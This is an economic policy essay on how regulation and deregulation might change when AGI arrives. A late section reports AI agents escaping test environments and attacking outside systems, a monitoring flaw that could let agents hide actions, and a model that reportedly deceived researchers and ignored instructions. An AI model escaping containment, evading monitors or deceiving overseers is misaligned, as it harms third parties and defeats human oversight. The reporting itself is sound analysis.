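In the United States, copyright has mainly cost developers money. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, the legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission. He also ruled that the company had no right to build a permanent library from more than seven million pirated copies. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 for each of about 500,000 books. It spent about that much on compute and infrastructure every two weeks in the third quarter of 2026.

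Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided a similar case in favour of Meta. He warned that training without permission would often be illegal, because a model could flood the market with works that compete with the originals, but the authors suing Meta had failed to prove such harm. A developer that lost a case like this could face damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, or up to $75 billion if the case covered as many books as Anthropic's settlement. A court can also order the destruction of infringing copies. If it treated the model as an infringing copy, the developer would have to repeat months of training.

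Congress could remove this risk by legalising training on any published work. That would save developers licence fees and lawyers' time, and might prevent a rare but severe setback. Japan has allowed most such training since 2019 and still has no frontier developer. This suggests that permissive copyright law alone does little, although Japan also lacks other things a frontier developer needs.

Repealing copyright restrictions would not create new text. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Developers increasingly train on model-generated text and on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming. Copyright restricts this material much less, so loosening it is probably becoming less useful for frontier training.

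### Researchers

Immigrants do much of American AI research. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, and 37% in the United States. A rule that kept such people out would remove skills that developers cannot replace quickly. So would a rule that barred them from using the best models, as the June 2026 directive on Fable 5 briefly did.

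Ordinary visa rules hinder frontier developers less than they hinder most employers. In September 2025 Trump introduced a $100,000 charge on new petitions for H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers, if the worker was still abroad. The charge was initially set to last a year. A university laboratory may be unable to pay it, but it is a small expense for a frontier developer that offers a researcher millions of dollars. The charge also did not apply to foreign graduates of American universities who switched from a student visa without leaving the country. Since early 2026 the annual H-1B lottery has also given higher-paid applicants better odds.

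Permanent residence is harder to get. People born in any one country can normally receive no more than 7% of the employment-based green cards issued each year, so Indian and Chinese researchers often wait many years. Those who stay on work visas find it harder to start a company, so the field may lose some new ideas.

A researcher who is refused an American visa may still work on frontier models abroad. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there. Looser visa rules could therefore do more to increase America's share of the talent than to speed up progress. They would speed up progress most by bringing in people who would otherwise work outside frontier AI, but nobody has measured how many such people there are.

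### From faster growth to an earlier date

Rules on electricity and chips mainly affect training compute, while rules on migration mainly affect algorithms. Effective compute combines the two, so forecasters can use it to estimate how either kind of deregulation would change the date when artificial general intelligence arrives.

Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used for frontier training grows four- to fivefold a year, and that better algorithms add a gain of about threefold a year. With the higher compute figure, effective compute grows 5 × 3 = 15-fold a year. Assume for illustration that AGI needs 1,000 times the effective compute of today's best models. If compute grows by a factor $c$ each year and algorithms by a factor $a$, effective compute has multiplied by $(ca)^T$ after $T$ years. Setting this equal to 1,000 and solving for $T$ gives

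$$T = \frac{\ln 1000}{\ln c + \ln a}$$

At published rates the wait is

$$T = \frac{6.908}{1.609 + 1.099} \approx 2.55 \text{ years}$$

If deregulation raised compute growth from fivefold to sixfold a year, with algorithms unchanged, the wait would be

$$T = \frac{6.908}{1.792 + 1.099} \approx 2.39 \text{ years}$$

AGI would arrive about two months sooner.

Two months is a small gain for such a large change. By the end of those 2.39 years, developers would need 55% more compute than they would otherwise have had. If all the extra compute came from more electricity, the power of the largest data centre would have to double about every eight months instead of every ten. Similarly, if migration reform increased the yearly gain from algorithms from 3-fold to 3.3-fold, AGI would come only about one month sooner.

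A new restriction could cost more time than this deregulation would save. Consider a moratorium that freezes training compute for six months while algorithms keep improving. Over six months, compute would otherwise have grown by a factor of $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24. Once growth resumes, making up that factor takes

$$\frac{\ln 2.24}{\ln 15} = \frac{0.805}{2.708} \approx 0.30 \text{ years}$$

or about 3.6 months. The delay is shorter than the freeze because algorithms provide about 41% of the growth in effective compute and do not stop. The Texas pause falls well short of such a freeze, since it covers new connections in one state while existing data centres keep running and developers keep building elsewhere.

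These results depend on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is poorly known. Researchers usually estimate it by comparing how much compute older and newer models needed to reach the same score, but newer models may also have had better training data, and some improvements work only at large scale. IFP thinks training efficiency may be rising at least tenfold a year. The table keeps the 1,000-fold target and changes only the yearly gain from algorithms.

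| Yearly gain from algorithms | Years to a 1,000-fold gain with compute growing 5-fold | Months saved if compute grows 6-fold | Months lost to a six-month freeze in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.29 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| 2-fold | 3.00 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 3-fold | 2.55 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| 10-fold | 1.77 | 0.9 | 2.5 |

Faster algorithmic progress makes rules on physical inputs less important, because compute contributes a smaller share of the growth and there is less time left to save. Faster compute growth saves more time if AGI is further away. If AGI requires a millionfold gain, sixfold compute growth would save nearly four months instead of two, but the six-month freeze would still delay AGI by 3.6 months.

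Pooling existing chips could do more than any of these repeals. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that putting American compute under one organisation would by itself bring the growth of training runs forward by about a year. At the rates above, a year's growth in compute equals about seven months of progress in effective compute. Deregulation that only lets companies build faster is unlikely to match that, because they would still be competing for the same chips and transformers.

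### When AI systems do the research

The formula treats algorithms and compute as independent, but AI systems running on chips now do part of the research that improves algorithms. IFP cites a simple forecast by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, in which AI does over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. It is unclear whether automation has already sped up progress. IFP reports that Anthropic's Mythos models were on a steeper trend in the company's own tests, while Epoch AI's data showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026, three months before Claude Fable 5.2 set its record.

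If AI researchers mostly find improvements that need few experiments, algorithms will improve faster on the same chips. Permits and export controls will then matter less, as in the last row of the table.

More chips could also mean more AI researchers and more experiments. In the extreme case, the rate of algorithmic progress is exactly proportional to the growth rate of compute. If compute then grew sixfold a year instead of fivefold, the yearly gain from algorithms would rise from 3-fold to 3.4-fold, and AGI would come 3.1 months sooner instead of 1.9. A six-month freeze on compute growth would stop all progress and delay AGI by the full six months.

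Automation might both speed up algorithmic progress to tenfold a year and make that progress depend entirely on growing compute. Sixfold compute growth would then save 2.2 months, close to the original answer, because the stronger dependence on compute nearly offsets the shorter time remaining. The freeze would still cause a six-month delay. So if AI research comes to depend on chips, automation increases the delay from a moratorium much more than it increases the time saved by quicker permits.

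A real freeze would probably delay progress by less than six months, since AI researchers could keep working on the chips they already had. The length of the delay would depend on how quickly they ran out of useful experiments to run on those chips. IFP gives compute shortages and diminishing returns to research as two reasons why even full automation might only keep progress at its current pace.

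## How rules on testing, release and liability affect the pace

A developer without chips or power cannot train a model, but rules on testing, release and liability mostly apply once a model exists, so they can delay AGI only indirectly. They might take up staff time, postpone revenue, make managers avoid legally risky projects, or keep new companies out of the field.

Each effect would show up differently in the data. Compliance work would raise a company's costs without changing its sales. Delayed releases would appear as gaps between launch dates in different countries, and later as lower spending on compute. If legal uncertainty mattered, companies would hold back finished products until regulators explained the rules. Barriers to entry would mean fewer new companies, with unusually many staying just below the size at which a rule applies.

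Economists have looked for these effects in other industries. Frontier AI is harder to study because it has only a few developers and they are growing too fast for a small change to stand out.

### French companies with 49 employees

In France, companies with 50 or more employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen used this threshold to estimate how labour regulation affects innovation.

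A company with 49 employees has a reason not to innovate, because a successful new product could push it over the 50-employee threshold. The share of companies that innovate does drop sharply just below 50 employees. Companies of that size might differ from others in some unrelated way, so the economists also examined how companies responded when foreign demand for their exports rose for reasons outside their control. Companies generally innovated more, but those just below the threshold responded much less.

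The regulation works like a 2.6% tax on profit and lowers total innovation by 5.7%, according to estimates from a model fitted to these patterns. Most of the loss comes from companies above a certain size, which each innovate less because the regulation reduces what they gain from growing.

If all AI progress slowed by 5.7%, the 2.55-year wait in the earlier example would lengthen by just under two months. But the French estimate is a poor guide to frontier AI, because frontier developers passed California's $500 million revenue threshold long ago and could hardly stay at the frontier while keeping their models below $10^{26}$ FLOP. Such thresholds are more likely to discourage smaller companies approaching them.

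Aghion and colleagues also found that the French rules reduced incremental innovation, but they found no fall in radical patents, which they identified by later citations or by the novelty of the text. A company that is going to cross the threshold anyway has reason to aim for a big success, since a small one may not cover the cost. Building AGI is about as big a gamble as a company can take, so this finding suggests a smaller effect on AI. But Griffith and Macartney, whose work Aghion and colleagues discuss, compared subsidiaries of multinational companies in different countries and found that strict job protection reduced radical innovation but not incremental innovation. A good deal of AI progress also consists of small improvements that add up, which is the kind of innovation the French rules reduced.

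### Compliance work

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 to any company that handles Europeans' personal data, wherever it is based. Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, studied 276,638 patenting companies outside the EU and compared them by how much their industries sell to European consumers. After the law took effect, the more exposed technology companies lost 2.1% of their profits while their sales held steady, which is consistent with harm from compliance costs. The effect faded after a year, so much of the cost was probably a one-off. Frey and Presidente do not claim to have proved that GDPR caused the loss, because exposure to Europe may be linked to something else they could not observe.

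Smaller companies bore most of the burden. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022), an earlier version of the study, found little effect on large technology companies, while profits at small ones fell almost twice as much as the average.

In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues used seven years of records from a global cloud provider. Two years after GDPR took effect, European companies stored 26% less data than comparable American ones and used 15% less computation. The researchers infer that the law made data 22% more expensive. It raised total production costs by only about 0.6% in software, and by less in services and manufacturing, because companies spend much more on computation than on data. Costs rose less for larger companies and for those that rely more heavily on computation.

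Frontier developers are large and spend heavily on computation, so they should be able to absorb the costs of a law like GDPR more easily than most companies. This is an extrapolation, because Demirer and colleagues excluded multinationals and did not measure effects on innovation.

Even a high estimate of compliance costs is small compared with what frontier developers spend on compute. VoxEU's *How data privacy regulation shaped firm performance globally* mentions reports that Facebook hired some 1,000 engineers, managers and lawyers in response to GDPR. If a frontier developer hired as many people at $1 million a year each, it would spend $1 billion a year, or 2.5% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter spending on compute and infrastructure. If every frontier developer cut its compute budget by that share, and compute then grew as fast as before, AGI would arrive three or four days later.

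Researchers' time is harder to replace. If compliance took up 5% of it and algorithmic progress slowed by as much, the 2.55-year wait would grow by about 19 days. A rule's effect on the pace therefore depends less on its cost than on whether it takes up the time of the people who design the models.

Some rules require little of developers. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should gather information and build expertise now, before they know what they will need to regulate, because this would barely slow developers down. They say the reporting rule that the Commerce Department later withdrew amounted to about five companies each sending one email every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes, but according to Winter and Bullock, no company the rule covered objected to the basic idea. They also say that state laws such as SB 53 mostly require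 documents similar to those developers already published voluntarily. Anthropic made the same point when it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025.

Winter and Bullock judge the burden from the text of the rules and don't measure it. Emailing a report takes less work than running the tests and having lawyers check the answers. Developers run many of these tests anyway, so the extra work is probably still small. Winter and Bullock accept that audits are a heavier burden than reports, but think the burden is still fairly light if the rules are well designed.

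But governments collect reports to act on them, and the action can delay a developer far more than the reporting did. The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 followed a report by outside researchers. Winter and Bullock expect a better-informed government to intervene less harshly in an emergency. That seems plausible, and if they are right, a reporting rule could even save developers time.

### Late releases

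*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for roughly six months in 2023 while they completed a mandatory security assessment. The dates suggest that much of the wait was also for the rules themselves. Baidu presented the chatbot in March, when China had no specific rules for generative AI, and opened it to the public on August 31, about two weeks after the new rules took effect. By early September, eleven companies had approval. Baidu kept training during the wait and announced a stronger model, ERNIE 3.5, in June.

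Europeans have also had to wait for AI products:

| Product | First public launch | Launch in the EU | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months |
| Anthropic's Claude website | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months |
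| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | 3 months |

Regulation caused at least some of these delays. Ireland's data protection regulator said that Google had not given it enough information about Bard, and Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU competition law for the largest platforms. Companies also launch late because they lack staff, translations or computing capacity, so the table overstates the effect of the rules. A new law does not always delay a release. OpenAI released GPT-5 in Europe and the United States on the same day in August 2025, five days after the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect.

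The developers in the table had already built these products, so their loss was in revenue. Suppose Europe provides a fifth of a developer's revenue, and each year's new model arrives there three months late. Even if European customers paid nothing while they waited, the developer would lose only 5% of its annual revenue. If all frontier developers cut their compute by 5% as a result, AGI would come about a week later. If they lost the European market altogether, it would come about a month later. The true figures are probably lower, because customers waiting for a new model usually keep paying for the old one, and investors may cover a temporary shortfall.

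A long ban on new releases in the United States would be more serious. Investors pay for data centres years before the revenue arrives, and they would have less reason to do so if they doubted that a developer could sell its next model.

Requiring a licence to train a model, which no current American, European or Chinese law does, could cause a longer delay. If a developer had to wait a month for a licence before training each of three successive models, AGI could arrive up to three months later, assuming the developer had no other good use for its chips while it waited.

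### Legal uncertainty and liability

Companies sometimes drop projects that the law would have allowed. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 650 German app developers. One in seven had removed an app because of GDPR's requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app that was already finished. More than a third said they did not know enough about the details of the law. One respondent had withdrawn several small apps partly because the legal situation was unclear. The survey reached only developers who were still in business, so it may understate the problem.

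The AI Act raises similar questions. Winter and Bullock point out that it regulates models, and that it is often unclear whether a modified model counts as a new one with its own duties. This matters to developers because they update their models constantly. The European Commission has partly answered this in its guidelines. As a rule of thumb, an outside company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

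Developers disagree about how risky this uncertainty is. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that explains how to comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign it, citing legal uncertainties for model developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, although Google warned that the Act and the code could slow the development and use of AI in Europe.

Clear rules can also become outdated. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the model behind its reasoning system R1. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define frontier models and update the definition regularly. That would keep the rule current, but a company planning a model two years ahead would know less about which duties will apply.

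Liability law is even less predictable, because a court decides after the harm what the developer should have done. From December 9, 2026, the EU's revised product liability rules will cover new software, including AI. People harmed by a defective product will be able to claim compensation without proving its maker was negligent.

Research on medicine suggests that liability can either discourage or encourage innovation. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that patenting of medical implants fell after the companies supplying plastics for them faced a surge in liability risk. In another study, they found that medical device patenting also fell after American states limited the liability of healthcare providers, probably because providers who face fewer lawsuits have less reason to buy devices that make treatment safer.

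Liability for AI could likewise discourage some products and encourage research on reliability. It should affect training less, because most claims come from people harmed by a product in use. A developer afraid of lawsuits can keep a model in-house and use it to build the next one.

### New companies

The most dramatic findings about GDPR concern new products. Janßen and colleagues examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. When the law took effect, about a third of the available apps disappeared, and the number of new apps fell by 47%. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much. Developers cannot tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a law that discourages weak ideas also prevents some successful ones. The size of the effect is uncertain, because GDPR applied to apps from around the world and the economists had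 few unaffected apps for comparison.

App development is very different from frontier AI because a modest legal bill can make an app unprofitable, while a company that can raise billions of dollars for chips can also afford lawyers. SB 53 exempts smaller developers from its heavier duties, and few start-ups train models large enough for it to apply.

The point about unpredictable success applies better to AI. Anthropic, for example, was a new company in 2021. If AGI depends on an idea that the present developers would miss, a rule that keeps one important start-up from forming could delay AGI more than all the paperwork at existing companies. But established developers could still copy the idea or buy the start-up if it got far enough to show that the idea worked.

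### Europe's lag

Europe has stricter digital laws than the United States and no frontier developer of its own, so critics of regulation often cite it as a warning. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, a RAND Europe report (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), puts European developers 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. It lists data regulation as one constraint, along with a shortage of compute (Europe hosts only 5% of the world's AI compute), little funding for start-ups, high electricity prices and a lack of top researchers.

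The compute shortage could account for most of the lag. The United States has received 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022, about 14 times Europe's share. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, that difference corresponds to a lag of about a year:

$$\frac{\ln (72/5)}{\ln 15} \approx 0.98 \text{ years}$$

This estimate is crude because European developers can rent chips abroad and several American companies share the American total. The same calculation for China, which has 10% of the compute, predicts a lag of nearly nine months, but Kimi K3 was only about five months behind. If the method exaggerates Europe's lag by the same proportion, compute would still explain nearly seven months of it. Data rules, capital and talent together would then explain at most about five months. Regulation may also contribute to the compute shortage if it raises the price of electricity or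 slows construction.

The AI Act can explain little of the gap, because its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, only about three months before Negele and colleagues finished collecting their evidence. Companies may have held back earlier because they expected the law, but European developers that wanted to reach the frontier in 2023 or 2024 mainly lacked chips and money.

Abiri cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who also thinks critics blame digital regulation too much for Europe's technology gap. She attributes the gap mainly to fragmented capital markets, punitive bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets. Bankruptcy, immigration and labour rules are also regulation, so if Bradford is right, Europe would gain little from repealing GDPR but might gain a lot from reforming these older laws. This fits what Aghion and colleagues found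 in France.

Even then, AGI would come sooner only if European developers overtook the American leaders or produced ideas that the leaders could use.

### Whether regulation can speed up innovation

The economist Michael Porter argued in the 1990s that well-designed environmental rules can lead companies to innovations that offset some or all of the cost of compliance. The Porter hypothesis has some support outside environmental policy. Frey and Presidente found that GDPR led companies to file more patents in technologies related to the law. Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian, cited by Aghion and colleagues, found more innovation in American states that had strengthened protection against dismissal. Employees may put more effort into new ideas when their employer cannot threaten to fire them and keep the profits.

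Rules can increase one kind of innovation without speeding up progress overall. The GDPR patents helped companies comply with GDPR, but profits still fell. Comparable rules for AI would encourage research on testing and controlling models, which would bring AGI closer only if it also made the models more capable.

Safety research sometimes produces methods that make AI systems more useful. In 2017, safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train an AI system using people's judgements of which of two behaviours was better. OpenAI later used a version of this method to turn a language model into ChatGPT. No law required the research, so it only indirectly supports the Porter hypothesis, which holds that well-designed regulation can spur innovation.

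Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, goes further than Porter, arguing that deregulation often fails to speed up innovation and that well-designed rules can do so. He is responding to companies such as Google, which have told the American government that misguided regulation holds back innovation and national competitiveness. He accepts that bad rules are costly, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, an American banking law that he says raised banks' costs by over $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest.

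His evidence comes mostly from other industries, and several of his examples do not support a claim about AI. Britain's financial regulator lets start-ups test products under supervision in a "sandbox", which cut the time needed for authorisation by 40%. AI developers need no licence, so a sandbox could not save them that time. In the United States, the median review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. A regulator with good funding and deadlines is clearly faster than one without them, but a drug company would be faster still with no review.

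California helped create a market for electric cars by requiring carmakers to sell zero-emission vehicles, but nobody proposes a law that requires companies to build AGI. Abiri also cites a meta-analysis of environmental regulation as proof that such rules consistently drive innovation, but in his footnote he describes its finding as higher productivity, which is a different outcome.

His evidence on AI itself is weak. He cites a survey in which 57% of institutional investors called regulatory clarity the main catalyst for growth, but the survey was about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies. IBM reported that it cleared outside data for use 58% faster after adopting common standards for recording where data comes from, but a company's account of its own internal procedures is little evidence of what a law would do. In a theoretical model he cites, minimal regulation never maximises consumer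 welfare, but it could still maximise the speed of development.

His examples give good reason to replace case-by-case oversight, like that of June 2026, with predictable rules, but they do not show that a developer facing no review would benefit from one.

Abiri's other main argument is that deregulation cannot give a country a lasting lead over its rivals. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 during 2024. Part of that fall occurred because the best models were nearing the maximum score and had little room left to pull ahead. But Kimi K3's five-month lag in July 2026 fits his view that leads last months rather than decades.

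Deregulation could bring AGI closer even if it gave America no lasting lead over China. Chinese developers have caught up partly by learning from methods and models that others published, so faster progress in America would speed them up too.

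## How loose rules could delay AGI

Deregulation could also delay AGI. If developers check their models less, serious incidents may become more common. After a bad enough incident, companies may stop work, customers and investors may lose trust, or a government may step in abruptly. Any of these could delay progress longer than the repealed rule did.

A repeal can delay AGI on average even if such an incident remains unlikely. It does so if the increase in the chance of a long stop, multiplied by the length of the stop, exceeds the time the repeal saves. In the earlier example, letting compute grow sixfold a year instead of fivefold saved about two months. Faster permits with that effect would delay AGI on average only if they also raised the chance of a one-year stop by about 16 percentage points. Sparing each frontier developer $1 billion a year in compliance costs saved three or four days,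 so an increase of one percentage point would be enough. The argument is therefore weak against faster permits and much stronger against dropping tests and audits, provided that tests and audits prevent incidents.

### Whether more checking prevents incidents

An AI agent is a system that takes actions on a computer by itself. In mid-July 2026 an agent based on two OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests.

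These incidents were not caused by the repeal of a rule. California's SB 53 was in force, but it does not specify how developers should contain a model during a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. An outside evaluator's misconfigured test environment had given the models internet access, and Anthropic had deliberately turned off the models' cyber safeguards for the test.

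The models therefore escaped during testing. A law that required more tests of this kind would have created more chances for such accidents, unless someone also inspected the test environments.

Inspections by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this. Outside inspection before July might well have prevented at least one of the incidents. No law has required such inspections, so the risk comes less from repealing current laws than from blocking future requirements, such as the audits in the FRONTIER Act.

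### What stopped and for how long

OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused some reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In RL, a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. OpenAI's largest planned RL run stayed on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the July attack and to preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. Astra had no part in the attack, according to CNA's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*, so OpenAI might have slowed down even without it.

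Anthropic paused less, stopping external cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, its riskiest RL environments, the simulated settings in which models practise. By August 31 it had resumed the evaluations and most RL training, according to the Russian-language report *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (2026). Some environments stayed off until staff had reviewed them or updated the software that blocks suspicious actions. Mills and Sabin note in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that the company had earlier said it would not need to pause if it followed its safety guardrails.

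In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped RL training and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences, and the agents found ways to escape and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and resumed training on October 1.

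OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model ignored instructions and tried to deceive researchers in internal tests (relayed in Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026), so customers waited roughly two to seven weeks longer than planned for an improved Astra.

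OpenAI's training pauses have ended, but the new procedures remain. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, describes training models without live internet access and reviewing their safety twice, before they move from research to use by employees and before their public release. The company says its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases".

### Whether the pauses slowed progress

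The table gives a generous estimate of the loss by assuming that all of a developer's progress stopped during each pause. It converts the pauses into points on Epoch AI's capability index at 15 points a year. It also assumes that OpenAI would otherwise have started its largest run right after the July attack, and that Anthropic's pause lasted a month.

| What stopped | Length | Resumed | Largest plausible loss |
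|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's RL training of models meant for release | Two weeks | By August 18 | 0.6 points |
| OpenAI's largest planned RL run | Up to six weeks | August 28 | 1.7 points |
| OpenAI's RL training and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | October 1 | 0.5 points |
| Anthropic's riskiest RL environments | Several weeks | Mostly by August 31 | 1.3 points |

The two-week pause probably fell within the six weeks, so OpenAI lost at most about 2.2 points, too little to detect on the index. The record shows no slowdown, since Claude Fable 5.2 was above the earlier trend in November. That model might have scored higher or come out sooner without Anthropic's pause.

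OpenAI's stricter security standards caused significant costs and delays to its frontier research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Some workloads remained paused in August while engineers moved them to safer environments. Staff must also halt an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert about a serious violation is false.

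The monitoring may cause a longer delay than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the computation it covers. If every frontier developer had to monitor all its computation, each could do a sixth less work with the same chips. At the growth rates used earlier, AGI would come about three and a half weeks later. The true delay is smaller because much of a developer's computation doesn't need monitoring.

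A developer can also make up for a pause afterwards, because its new chips keep arriving. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a laboratory whose compute quadruples each year and which normally uses half of it to make its AI more capable. If it starts a year late, it can repeat its original progress month by month with an eighth of its compute, and it can catch up by using more.

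Even if OpenAI never made up the time lost to a pause, AGI would not necessarily arrive later. If Anthropic would have built AGI first anyway, the pause would change only when OpenAI builds it.

### Why repealing laws would not end the pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic decided on these pauses themselves, so repealing AI laws would not have restarted the training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*.

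Safety may now limit how fast some developers can progress. Dong's *OpenAI押注Astra*, a Chinese account of a *Time* article, reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says confidence in safety now limits the company's progress just as compute does. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. No law yet requires developers to hold off training until they have produced such documents.

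The law may still have influenced the decisions. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told AI companies to stop pretending they needed permission to slow down. He also said they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). If fear of liability contributed to those decisions, shielding developers from lawsuits could shorten future pauses. Repealing SB 53 would remove little pressure because its fines are small.

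Competition is more likely to shorten pauses, because a company losing customers to a rival has a strong reason to keep delays short. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports that OpenAI's revenue grew 18% between the first and second quarters of 2026, to $6.7 billion, which disappointed some investors because Anthropic was growing faster. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was over $11.5 billion. Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon, but that its two-week training pause would affect later releases.

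Liu also reports that some online commenters doubted OpenAI's explanation and suspected that a company could use safety as an excuse when a training run was going badly. Outsiders cannot easily tell which explanation is true. If the commenters were right, some of the lost time had nothing to do with safety.

### How competition affects caution

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this pressure in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability $c$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest $c - s$ wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$, in which case every team gets nothing. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets $1 - e$, where $e$ measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other.

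Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the strongest team leads the next by $\Delta$. If the second team lets the leader win, it can expect $s(1 - e)$, where $s$ is the leader's safety level. It can overtake by setting its own safety just below $s - \Delta$, which gives it an expected payoff of almost $s - \Delta$. Overtaking pays if

$$s - \Delta > s(1 - e), \quad \text{or} \quad s > \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

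The leader therefore chooses a safety level of $s = \Delta / e$, where $\Delta$ is its lead, or full safety if its lead is larger than $e$. If $e = 1$, meaning that losing is as bad as a disaster, a leader with a lead of 0.3 accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

More teams make the race more dangerous because the two strongest are likely to be closer in capability. More information can also make it more dangerous, because a leader that sees a close rival knows it has to cut safety to stay ahead, while a team that knows nobody's capability, including its own, can't tell whether cutting safety will change the result. The table gives the average chance of disaster when $e = 1$ and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

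| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

The model predicts how much risk the winner takes, not when it wins. For the pauses, it implies that a developer with a small lead will find it hard to stay cautious. It also suggests that a law requiring developers to publish their capabilities could make them less careful. That conclusion depends on treating the race as a single contest. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reports that Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh studied two companies that keep choosing how fast to advance, and found that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

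In this second paper, Gan models how fast laboratories develop AI when each gains from arriving first but bears only part of the danger it adds. Each laboratory races harder when there are more of them. If one slows down alone, its rivals also slow down, but by less. In the model, three competing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, compared with 69 months if a common rule sets their pace. The figures are illustrative, because Gan takes the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

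Gan's results suggest that audits alone do little to slow the race. Under the White House accord, for example, each company still has as much to gain from speeding up as before. In this model, repealing audit requirements would therefore speed up the race only a little. Lifting a common limit on speed would have a much larger effect, but no such limit exists.

In the model, if every laboratory immediately published all it learned about making AI more capable, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would choose if they decided together. Real open-source releases come later and leave out much of the research, so they would probably slow the laboratories less.

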